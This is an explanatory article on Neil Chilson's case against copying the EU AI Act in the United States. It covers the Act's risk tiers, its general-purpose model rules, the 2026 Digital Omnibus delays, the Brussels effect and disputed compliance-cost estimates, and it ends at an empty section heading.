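# Neil Chilson's case against the EU AI Act as a model for the United States

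## Neil Chilson, the EU AI Act and the Brussels effect

Neil Chilson is an American lawyer and computer scientist who argues that the United States should not regulate artificial intelligence the way the European Union does. He also argues that states such as Colorado, whose governor signed a broad AI statute in May 2024, were bringing the European approach to America. His argument rests on three claims: the EU AI Act is badly designed, its burdens hold back innovation, and American states are copying it. These claims can be true or false independently, since a law can be badly designed without doing much to hold back innovation, and a state can write a bad law without copying the EU's.

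### Chilson and the Abundance Institute

Chilson holds computer science degrees from Harding University and the University of Illinois and a law degree from George Washington University. He practised telecommunications and privacy law before joining the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and antitrust agency. According to his FTC biography page, *Neil Chilson*, he advised acting chairman Maureen Ohlhausen and became acting chief technologist in July 2017. The FTC polices technology companies mostly after the fact, by bringing cases against those it thinks have broken a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The EU AI Act relies much more on ex ante regulation, meaning duties that a company must meet before its product goes on sale.

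After the FTC, Chilson led technology policy and related grant-making at Stand Together, the philanthropic network that Charles Koch founded. According to Stand Together's *Neil Chilson*, he is the first person known to have sent a federal regulator AI-written comments in the name of AI bots. He also worked on "reducing barriers to innovation" at the Charles Koch Institute and at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson*.

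Chilson is now head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a US think tank that promotes emerging technologies. According to his witness biography for an April 2025 House hearing, *About Neil* (U.S. Congress, 2025), his aim there is to create a policy and cultural environment in which technologies such as AI "can develop and thrive". A month before the hearing, he and a colleague advised the government on its planned AI strategy in *Comment on Request for Information* (Chilson and Smith, 2025). Taylor Barkley, the institute's director of public policy, has separately called on Congress to pass federal preemption, a national law that would displace state laws on the same subject. Barkley concedes that the wording on offer "may not be perfect" but prefers it to a different rule in every state.

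### What the Act regulates

The EU AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Nagrath (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act binds any provider in the world whose models or systems reach users in the EU, and that American companies are the leading suppliers of both. In the Act, a "provider" is the developer of a model or system, and a "deployer" is anyone who uses the system in their own work, such as a bank or an employer.

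American readers will be unfamiliar with the EU AI Act's origin in European product safety rules, such as those for toys and lifts. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that, as a result, the law treats an AI system mainly as a product that someone sells, and much less as part of a bureaucratic process for making decisions about people.

The Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers:

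- **Prohibited.** The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, counts nine banned practices. Social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, is one of them.
- **High-risk.** These are uses where errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is an example.
- **Subject to transparency duties.** A chatbot must make clear to its users that they are dealing with a machine.
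- **Minimal risk.** Most AI falls here, spam filters included, and the Act leaves it almost alone.

A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as with some AI in robot-assisted surgery. Or its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, remote biometric identification and several other fields. The provider of a listed system can avoid the high-risk classification by showing that the system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

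The maker of a CV-sorting tool, for example, must set up a process for finding and reducing risks over the tool's whole life. It must check its training data for errors and for bias that could lead to discrimination. It must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give employers usable instructions, and design the tool so that a person can oversee and override it. The tool must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against attack, and the company must have a quality management system. The company then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the tool meets the requirements. It does this check itself; of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor. After the sale, it must keep monitoring the tool and report serious incidents. The employer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent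 person in charge of oversight, keep the logs, and tell applicants that it is using the system.

### General-purpose models, systemic risk and fines

The tiers are use-based regulation because they apply to what somebody does with AI. Parliament and the member states' governments added a second set of rules during the negotiations, which applies to the model itself. These rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products.

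Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they count as having "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk, for example to public health or security, that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread through the EU at scale.

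Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall into this class when its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computer. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a token is a fragment of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters therefore crosses the line after about 17 trillion tokens:

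6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 10<sup>25</sup>

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission can place a smaller model in the class on other grounds. Providers of models in the class must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

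Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see these rules as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but doubt whether they are enforceable and future-proof. A fixed compute figure does age quickly, though the Commission can change it. The distinction between rules for uses and rules for models matters to any criticism of the Act, because a good objection to a list of high-risk uses may not apply to the testing of very large models, and vice versa.

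Article 99 sets the maximum fines. A company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group with a turnover of €100 billion, that is €7 billion. Breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems, carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%, and misleading the authorities carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. Providers of general-purpose models face the same €15 million or 3% maximum under a separate article. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

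### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

In the summer of 2026, the EU amended the Act before much of it had begun to apply. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties on high-risk systems were due to start, and postponed those duties by a year or more. The dates below come from its text and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

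| Date | What applies from then | Original date, if changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions; duty to promote staff's AI literacy | |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models | |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application, including those for general-purpose models | |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 | New prohibition; marking was due 2 August 2026 |
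| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |

As of December 2026, the Act's prohibitions, transparency duties and rules for AI models are in effect, but no company has to meet the high-risk requirements yet, so any estimate of their cost is still a forecast.

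The EU's own explanation for the delay is awkward for the Act's defenders. The Omnibus cites late technical standards and late national authorities, which produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The standards matter because the high-risk duties are worded generally. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply, but without a standard it has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption.

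How much the Omnibus changed beyond the dates is in dispute. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, had already criticised the Act for overregulation and for asking too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real": Brussels bought itself time. That is fair for the core requirements, which survive nearly intact, and the Omnibus itself professes to leave the level of protection where it was. Some of the relief is real all the same. The definition of a safety component is narrower, which takes AI for convenience or performance tuning out of it. Machinery moves to its own sectoral law, although the Commission must write matching AI requirements into that law by August 2028. And if a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can go on selling that type without meeting the requirements for as long as the design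 does not change significantly. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement in a way that affects American companies. The AI Office, a body inside the Commission, now has sole authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. These include the main chatbots of the large American labs. The office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover to force it to cooperate with an investigation or correct a breach.

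### The Brussels effect

Chilson's warning about the states is part of an older discussion of how European rules spread beyond Europe. Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed it in a 2020 book of that name. She describes two ways the rules spread.

The first, which Bradford calls the de facto effect, requires no action by foreign governments. A multinational company has to meet the EU's rules to sell in Europe, finds it cheaper to make one product than two, and applies the European standard everywhere. Bradford gives five conditions for this. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, who are less mobile than capital. The company must also find it impractical to vary its product or conduct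 by region.

The second route is the de jure effect, in which other governments adopt laws modelled on the EU's. The first route can contribute to the second, because a company that already follows the European rules worldwide has a reason to lobby for the same rules at home, so that its domestic rivals bear the same costs.

For AI, the last of the five conditions largely determines which rules spread. Training a second frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so a rule about training is likely to affect the model wherever it is used. A company can more easily confine a duty to inform job applicants to its European offices. But companies do not always limit their compliance to Europe when they could. In Techdirt in August 2026, Mike Masnick judged that the watermark Anthropic had begun to put into text from its Claude models to comply with the Act was broader than the law requires.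 Where such marks reach customers outside Europe, the Act's influence is spreading by the de facto route. The example is not clear-cut, because Google appears to have been doing something similar with Gemini already.

Evidence for the legislative route is thin so far. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written before the Act's adoption, predicted only a limited Brussels effect, although EU policymakers hoped to set a world standard. A later study for CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that Peru had passed laws echoing the European model and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. In a newspaper essay, Bradford (2025) listed more countries working on AI laws, including Australia and India, and urged Europe to lead while the United States retreats. But a country can write an AI law without copying the EU's. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*,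 describes this alternative, in which the Act is one experiment among several and governments learn from each other rather than follow a single model.

Chilson's claim about Colorado is that European rules spread there by the legislative route, though to a US state rather than a foreign country. Proving this would require evidence that the state's legislators took their rules from Europe, and a resemblance between the two texts is only a start. Some scholars who are more sympathetic to regulation also hope the Act will not spread. *An American's Guide* calls it "not well-designed to be exported", but also warns that deregulatory forces are gathering on both sides of the Atlantic.

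## Chilson's objections to the Act's design

Chilson criticised the Act by name in November 2022, when it was still a proposal. In *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations*, he and technology policy analyst Adam Thierer told American lawmakers to avoid the EU's "heavy-handed approach" (Chilson and Thierer, 2022). They objected to the Act's conformity assessments, its fines and its cost to small companies. They also saw it as applying the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a new technology is safe before they release it. They wrongly expected a new European AI board to enforce the rules, but the board only advises, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

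Their paper came out four weeks before ChatGPT and a month before EU governments agreed on a draft with rules for general-purpose models, so it criticizes the high-risk rules. Chilson was still citing it in March 2025. But he has set out his broader principles in documents about American policy, so applying them to the Act as adopted takes some inference.

### General-purpose models

In their March 2025 comment to the White House science office, Chilson and Smith asked for a "use-based approach", arguing that AI models are general-purpose software and "pose no inherent consumer risks until applied to specific purposes". The same model can draft a wedding speech, mark an exam or write a fraudulent email, and its developer usually has no control over which of these a user asks for.

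If the law holds a model's developer responsible, Chilson and Smith expect the developer to restrict what the model can do and which topics and viewpoints it will engage with. They also expect litigation to hurt small and open-source developers most, because large companies can afford the lawyers. They prefer the approach of New York's deepfake law, which targets people who make and spread harmful images, not the makers of image generators.

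The Act's high-risk tier largely follows this principle. It covers a CV sorter because of what the software does, and it does not cover a language model merely for being powerful. Chilson and Smith themselves want federal officials to check whether a proposed AI rule allows for the different risks of fields such as healthcare and entertainment, and the Act's tiers are meant to allow for such differences.

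The chapter on general-purpose models directly conflicts with the principle. It applies before anyone has put the model to a particular use, and its strictest duties depend largely on how much computation went into training. Several European analysts also see a departure from the principle. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes the compute thresholds as a significant shift from the Act's original technology-neutral, context-based design. *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the category of general-purpose models "inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach". Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns "systemic risk" into a flexible legal category without resolving the uncertainty behind it.

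Some critics of the high-risk rules defend this chapter. In the essay *Let Europeans use AI*, Grimm calls the high-risk rules "unworkable" but wants to keep the duties for models with systemic risk. These duties apply only to the most powerful models and are meant to reduce the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

Chilson's principle is weakest on these dangers. A school that builds a quiz on a large model has no way to test whether that model would help somebody make a pathogen, and no reason to try. The developer can run that test before release, including on versions without safeguards, and only the developer can protect its own copy of the model from theft. Punishing the bad actor afterwards does little if that actor is a foreign intelligence service. Chilson and Smith were also writing about *consumer* risks, which most of these are not. Chilson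 does accept that AI can help with cyberattacks as well as cyber defence, and in April 2025 he answered that the United States has to stay ahead.

Chilson has a better case against the basic duties, which also apply to modest general-purpose models, though some open-source models are exempt from some of them. For example, the required copyright policy does not address the risk from pathogens. The duty to inform companies that build on a model is easier to defend by Chilson's own standards, because those companies can hardly take responsibility for an application if they do not know the model's limits.

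Chilson has also complained that American states want developers to make sure a model can never be used to hurt somebody, which he considers impossible. The Act is less strict, requiring developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Chilson and Smith suggest a "safe harbor" law that would exempt developers from other requirements if they followed a set of light-touch practices. They would thus accept some standards for model developers, as long as following them is optional and brings legal protection.

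### Who is responsible

Chilson and Smith want liability to fall on "deployers", by which they mean the companies that build applications on top of a model. In the Act, a deployer is the customer who uses the finished product. A firm that builds a CV sorter on an OpenAI model is a deployer in their sense but a provider under the Act.

Much of the disagreement over high-risk systems is about terminology. The Act puts the heaviest duties on the firm that built the CV sorter, which is roughly where Chilson wants responsibility placed. OpenAI would have separate duties as a model developer, but it would not have to manage the risks of another company's hiring tool. The law professors Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst write in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose system for a high-risk use also becomes a provider and takes on the high-risk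 duties.

Much of Chilson's worry about model developers concerns lawsuits, but the Act gives injured people no right to sue them. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive still covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, so Kaminski and Selbst go too far in concluding that no harmonised EU liability law supplements the Act. People can claim under the directive for injury, damaged property and lost data, and the maker of a defective component can also be liable. By Chilson's reasoning, the directive may deserve more criticism than the AI Act.

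### The definition of AI

In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) told a House subcommittee that President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered far too much software. The order defined AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for goals set by people. Chilson said this definition appeared to include search engines, social media feeds, targeted advertising, video game bots and insurance models. He also cited a former Microsoft executive's remark that the definition probably covered financial software from the 1980s.

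That testimony was not about the EU, but the Act's definition is similar. It covers systems that produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can influence physical or virtual environments. It is narrower in that the system must *infer* how to produce its output, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. That probably excludes the 1980s financial software, but the definition still covers many feeds, advertising systems and insurance models. *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* has a section on the Act's "overly broad" definition.

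Chilson's testimony also contains the best reply to this objection. Congress had used the same definition in a 2020 law to promote government spending on AI, and he thought it did little harm there because no duties for software developers depended on it. Under the Act, too, meeting the definition creates no duties for most AI developers. A video game bot may meet it, but its maker usually has nothing to do, whereas an insurance model becomes high-risk if it assesses or prices life or health cover for individuals. CFG's explainer, *EU AI Act*, also says that attention to context should keep the law from applying to "everything that runs on a chip".

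The breadth of the high-risk list is a more serious problem. Grimm counts as high-risk both an electrician's software that assigns staff to jobs by availability and skill, and a small water utility's system that automatically adjusts valves to prevent burst pipes. The electrician's case is less certain than he suggests, because the Act refers to assigning tasks by "individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", and availability is hardly a personal trait. Skill might be one, but an electrician should not need a lawyer to find out whether the software is high-risk.

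### Duties before harm

Chilson and Thierer's main complaint is that rules of this kind treat new software as "guilty until proven innocent", since developers would have to "affirmatively demonstrate that their technology is not harmful" before using it. They took the second phrase from an article by Kaminski, who has since concluded with Selbst that the Act is "not really a precautionary regulatory framework". Most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, and authorities mostly become involved after something has gone wrong.

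Chilson and Thierer also made two technical objections to certification. The first was that a government certificate for a learning algorithm means little without the data, because the data determine what the algorithm learns. This objection does not apply to the Act, which requires providers to check that their training, validation and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

Their second objection was that developers now release new versions weekly or even daily, and certification would slow them to "the speed of government". Self-assessment removes most of the waiting, but developers must still do a new assessment after each substantial modification. A company that updates its product weekly has to keep checking whether its latest change was substantial.

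Chilson and Thierer instead recommend voluntary audits, backed by existing law: lawsuits for negligence or breach of contract, product recalls, and rules on consumer protection and discrimination. Chilson made a similar argument in 2024, noting that the United States has no "Federal Computer Agency". He said the country applies general laws to harmful uses of software and regulates particular industries such as medical devices and aviation.

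Medical devices and aviation are awkward examples for an opponent of ex ante rules. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. If Chilson accepts these requirements, he does not oppose all ex ante duties, and the question is whether hiring, credit and education are dangerous enough to need them. He can reasonably answer that a faulty CV sorter does not endanger lives as a faulty aircraft does.

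Defenders of the Act reply that enforcement after the fact can come too late. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, presents the Act as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to change while it is new, but that people depend on it by the time its harms are well understood. Some harms are also hard for victims to see. A job applicant rejected by a program will rarely know how it treated other applicants, and cannot sue over a pattern that nobody has recorded. The Act's logging and documentation duties produce that record. The later enforcement Chilson prefers would often need the same evidence.

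Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for internal affairs, defends the Act more generally, saying in Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) that its "guardrails" are needed to build trust. Kaminski and Selbst note that the Act gives promoting AI uptake the same standing among its purposes as protecting health, safety and rights. Neither Brunner's statement nor the Act's declared purpose is empirical evidence that the rules make people trust and use AI more.

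### A teacher's quiz tool under both systems

Grimm imagines a maths teacher who, in the spring of 2028, spends a weekend building a tool for one class. Pupils take a quiz every week, and the tool generates homework to suit each pupil's level. Grimm built a version in 20 minutes. By the spring of 2028, the postponed duties for such uses will be in force, and the teacher would have to work through these steps:

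1. **Is it AI?** If the tool adds up correct answers and picks worksheets by a rule that the teacher wrote, the Act probably does not cover it, even if an AI wrote the code. If a language model marks the answers or writes the homework, it does.
2. **Does the Act apply to a teacher who sells nothing?** Grimm thinks so, though without much confidence. Putting a system into service for one's own use counts, and the exemption for personal use does not extend to work.
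3. **Is the use high-risk?** Annex III lists systems that evaluate "learning outcomes", including those that use the results to steer a pupil's learning.
4. **Is there an exemption?** There is one for narrow or merely preparatory tasks, but not for systems that profile people. A tool that keeps an estimate of each pupil's ability probably does.
5. **What follows?** The teacher takes on the same duties as the maker of a CV sorter, from risk management to the conformity assessment, and must register the tool in an EU database. A public school must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using it.

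Under Chilson's approach, the teacher could use the tool on Monday. The school would still have to obey the laws on discrimination and pupils' privacy, but nobody would have to file anything just because the tool uses AI.

Suppose the tool underrates pupils whose first language is not English, and gives them easier homework all year. Their parents would first have to notice the problem. They could then complain to the school or to federal civil rights officials, but a lawsuit would be difficult because American courts have generally rejected claims for "educational malpractice". And since *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private plaintiffs cannot use the main federal ban on racial and national-origin discrimination in schools to challenge unintended effects.

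For a single classroom, Chilson's approach still seems better. The teacher knows the pupils, sees the homework and can stop using the tool at any time, while the Act's paperwork would take far longer than building the tool. But if a company sells the same tool to 5,000 schools, it can see patterns across them that no single teacher can, and it can spread the cost of checking over many customers. One of Grimm's readers objects on similar grounds that using such a tool at scale "does merit careful consideration", and finds each of the required steps reasonable. The weakness in the Act's design is that the tier depends on the type of use and hardly at all on how many people it affects, so the teacher and the company start with nearly the same duties.

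Chilson and Smith propose a federal "sandbox" for new products, in which agencies relax particular rules for a limited time while they and the company learn about the risks. The Act also requires member states to offer sandboxes, with priority access for small companies. These provide supervised testing and a final report that the company can use to help show compliance. But they mostly prepare companies for the high-risk duties, which the teacher would still have to meet afterwards.

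### AI as a product

Kaminski and Selbst object to the design for a different reason: they find product safety law a strange tool for protecting people's rights. Product safety law tolerates some harm and relies on recalls when there is too much of it. Fundamental rights cases normally depend on whether someone's right was violated, however small the measurable damage. The Act's stated aim is to protect both safety and rights, but it requires outside assessors to check many safety-related products while letting most providers of systems that affect rights certify themselves. People can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act does not give them a right to sue the provider. The authority may have little experience with rights; Finland, for example, planned to use its transport and communications agency as the main point of contact.

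*Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) comes to a similar conclusion. The Act's rules on data and testing can reduce bias in the technical sense, but the Act is "ill-suited" to preventing discrimination in the legal sense, which is still left to Europe's existing equality laws. Chilson and Thierer also think existing discrimination law is the right tool for biased algorithms, and they conclude that the extra duties are unnecessary. Kaminski and Selbst, by contrast, are troubled by how little the Act gives the people affected.

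The product model also assumes that a system has an intended purpose. A general-purpose model, unlike a lift, doesn't have one, which is partly why the EU had to write a separate chapter for such models. Kaminski and Selbst also think the law as a whole "could turn out to be quite permissive", because so much of its content depends on technical standards, most of them still unwritten.

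## Whether compliance costs and Europe's record support the warning

Chilson made his economic argument in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (Chilson, 2025), his written testimony to a House antitrust subcommittee on 2 April 2025. He said that the AI industry was highly competitive and that overregulation was the biggest threat to it. As signs of competition, he listed $131.5 billion in venture capital for AI start-ups in 2024, 1,812 newly funded AI companies in a year, and 11 developers with models at the level of GPT-4. These appear to be worldwide totals, although he was arguing about American leadership.

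Chilson's case that regulation harms competition starts with the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want. On this theory, established companies lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, and consumers get higher prices and less choice. Chilson adds that compliance costs fall hardest on small and new companies, which lack the lawyers and administrators that large companies already employ. This point does not depend on Stigler's theory, because a rule that every large company opposed could still do more damage to small ones.

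Stigler's theory fits the AI Act poorly. In July 2025, according to the news site PYMNTS, the heads of 40 European technology companies, including ASML, Philips and Siemens, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Companies do not usually ask to delay a law that protects them. The Act's strictest rules for AI models also apply only to the largest models. Nagrath cites an estimate that 12 developers have crossed the compute threshold, seven of them American and one European.

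Chilson discusses Europe in one paragraph of his testimony. He says the EU has adopted laws with "intentionally global effect" and has tended to enforce them against American companies, which he calls "protectionist and potentially anticompetitive". He mentions the AI Act only in a footnote, for its maximum fine of 7% of global revenue. Nagrath's figures show why that fine worries American companies. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so a 7% fine could reach almost $20 billion, more than its projected AI revenue of $13 billion. But the same formula applies to Siemens, and the letter from European companies makes it hard to see the Act as a favour to them.

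### What compliance costs

Most of the cost figures in this debate come from one study for the European Commission, written before the EU had settled the law's text. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, listed the tasks that each planned requirement would create, estimated the hours using standard tables from Germany's statistical office, and calculated the cost of those hours. For an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop, the requirements on data, record-keeping, user information, human oversight and accuracy came to €29,277 a year, or about 17% of the development cost. The team expected the annual cost to fall by around 36% by 2025, because companies would do some of the work anyway and get faster at the rest.

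The quality management system costs much more. Renda and colleagues estimate that setting one up and getting a first product through assessment costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. Of that annual sum, €62,400 pays for one full-time employee to oversee compliance. Hiring that person would add 10% to the staff of a ten-person company but 0.1% to the staff of a company of 1,000.

The table gives first-year costs for a company with no quality system that wants to sell one high-risk product. The figures for ten employees are derived from the study's division into fixed and variable costs.

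| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €177,000–252,000 | €17,700–25,200 |
| 50 | €216,000–319,000 | €4,300–6,400 |
| 100 | €264,400–401,450 | €2,600–4,000 |

The company of ten pays more than six times as much per employee as the company of 100. This supports Chilson, but the gap is partly an assumption. Renda and colleagues took the numbers for smaller companies from a single expert and treated half of the set-up costs, and half of most audit costs, as fixed.

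Some of these estimates are too high for the Act as adopted because they include audits and reviews by outside assessors, which most providers of Annex III systems do not need. Without those, the ten-person company would pay roughly €130,000 to €185,000. But Renda and colleagues left out legal advice, for which they found hourly rates of €250 to €1,600, and did not estimate the sales a company loses while it waits for certification.

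### The dispute over the €31 billion figure

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study to reach much more alarming figures. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, he also estimated that a high-risk system would cost a small or medium-sized company up to €400,000.

CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had apparently applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although the study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk. CEPS is right. The study's totals for the EU from 2021 to 2025 add up to about €4.4 billion, a seventh of Mueller's figure, though they leave out the cost of new quality systems.

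CEPS's criticism of the €400,000 figure is less convincing. It suggests that Mueller just added a year's upkeep to the highest set-up cost, but the study gives €401,450 as the upper estimate for a company with 100 employees. Mueller made a smaller mistake. According to Tech Monitor, his report applied the figure to businesses with up to 50 employees, for which the study's upper estimate is €319,000.

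The number increased when it was repeated. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, wrote that a quality system costs "at least" €400,000 and would cut the profit of an average smaller company by 40%. He assumed a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. On the same assumptions, upkeep in later years would take about 7% of profit.

Commission staff had a different reply to Mueller. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), they call it "misleading" to count quality systems because most companies that make AI already have them. Medical device makers may already have them, but a new software company probably doesn't. Even for a 50-person company that only has to upgrade its system, Renda and colleagues estimate a first-year cost of €159,000 to €202,000.

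### Relief for small companies

The Act tries to reduce the burden on small companies. It lets them use a simplified form for technical documentation, tells outside assessors to charge them less, and requires a quality system only in proportion to the provider's size. In the 2024 text, companies with fewer than ten employees could also simplify parts of the quality system. The Commission later proposed extending this option to all small and medium-sized companies. These measures shorten the paperwork, but a small provider must still meet every core requirement for a high-risk system.

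Until the postponed high-risk duties apply, interviews give some idea of what it takes to prepare for them. *Making digital regulation work*, which drew on interviews with 23 AI providers in the EU, estimates that a company needs 6 to 12 months to implement one technical standard, and the standards bodies were planning about 35. FORSEE's *Digital SMEs' perspectives on the economic viability of AI* (2026) covers 20 small digital companies that already use AI. None said that AI had made their company more profitable. They mentioned EU compliance as a concern, but also the cost of testing, data preparation, training, security and checking the AI's output.

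Chilson's claim about small companies is therefore plausible for those that build high-risk systems, but it has little bearing on most AI companies, whose products fall outside that tier. Renda and colleagues were undecided about the harm to small companies. They warned that quality systems could create "an entry barrier", but also that the harm "should not be overstated". Some companies told them that they might avoid high-risk products. If many do, the Act's measured compliance costs will look small, and the main loss will be the products that companies chose not to build.

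### Europe's weakness in AI is older than the Act

Chilson's testimony does not claim that the Act caused Europe to fall behind in AI. Philip Meissner, a management professor, comes closer to that claim in ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026), where he argues that the rules may already be holding companies back.

Europe is far behind the United States in both large AI models and start-up funding. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) says that American organisations produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese organisations 15 and European organisations 3. ANSA (2024) reports that US companies receive 61% of global funding for AI start-ups and EU companies 6%.

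Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, is the best-known European the critics cite. In *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), known as the Draghi report and written at the Commission's request, he harshly criticizes regulation and counts around 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators. In a passage that Collison quotes in *Draghi on Europe*, he gives the AI Act's compute threshold as an example of rules that dictate business practices in advance. In a sentence quoted by Legal Dive, he also comes close to Chilson's cost argument, saying that the net effect of the burden favours "only larger companies", often from outside the EU.

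But Draghi dates the problem to the mid-1990s. European workers produced 95% as much per hour as Americans in 1995 and now produce less than 80%, mainly because Europe missed the first internet boom. Outside the technology sector, productivity has grown about as fast in Europe as in the United States over the past twenty years. Draghi published these findings only weeks after the AI Act entered into force and months before its first duties applied, so they cannot be evidence of what the Act did. (The Commission had proposed the law in 2021, and investors may have reacted to it early, but not by 25 years.)

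Draghi blames several other things:

- **Capital.** The EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% for the United States.
- **Fragmented markets.** A company that wants to grow has to deal with different rules in each member state. Of the 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that went on to be worth over $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad.
- **Research.** Governments spread their money across too many programmes, and universities turn too few inventions into products.
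- **Energy.** European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters for data centres.

According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, Draghi attributes the American lead in AI mainly to the size of Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud businesses, their partnerships with companies such as OpenAI, and venture capital.

These causes overlap. Draghi thinks that European venture capital is scarce partly because fragmented markets give investors less to invest in. Fragmentation is also a regulatory problem, but a different one from strict AI rules, because even mild rules can burden a company if there are 27 sets of them, and one common law can help. This part of Europe's record supports Chilson's complaint about a "patchwork" of American state laws, and his call for one national rule, more than it supports his case against the AI Act. Meyers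 (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, also argues that EU-level rules can reduce fragmentation, but worries that companies will still face different interpretations of the Act because so many national authorities will enforce it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and has a longer record than the AI Act. In his 2025 speech, Draghi cited research that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for European companies compared with American ones. He was milder about the AI Act, calling it "another source of uncertainty". He said its first rules had taken effect "without major complications", but he wanted to pause the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. He also wanted to judge models by risks already demonstrated, which is close to what Chilson wants.

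AI adoption in Europe has at least grown. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, finds that it rose on average between 2021 and 2025, though small companies lagged behind large ones in every country studied. The Act's high-risk duties had not begun, so they cannot directly explain that lag. In a survey reported in Hale (2026), *Study finds European firms are getting more out of AI*, European businesses were even ahead of small North American ones in getting AI into use. Using AI does not make Europe a producer of it, however, and Nagrath reports that chatbots developed in the United States receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic.

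### Products that arrived late or not at all

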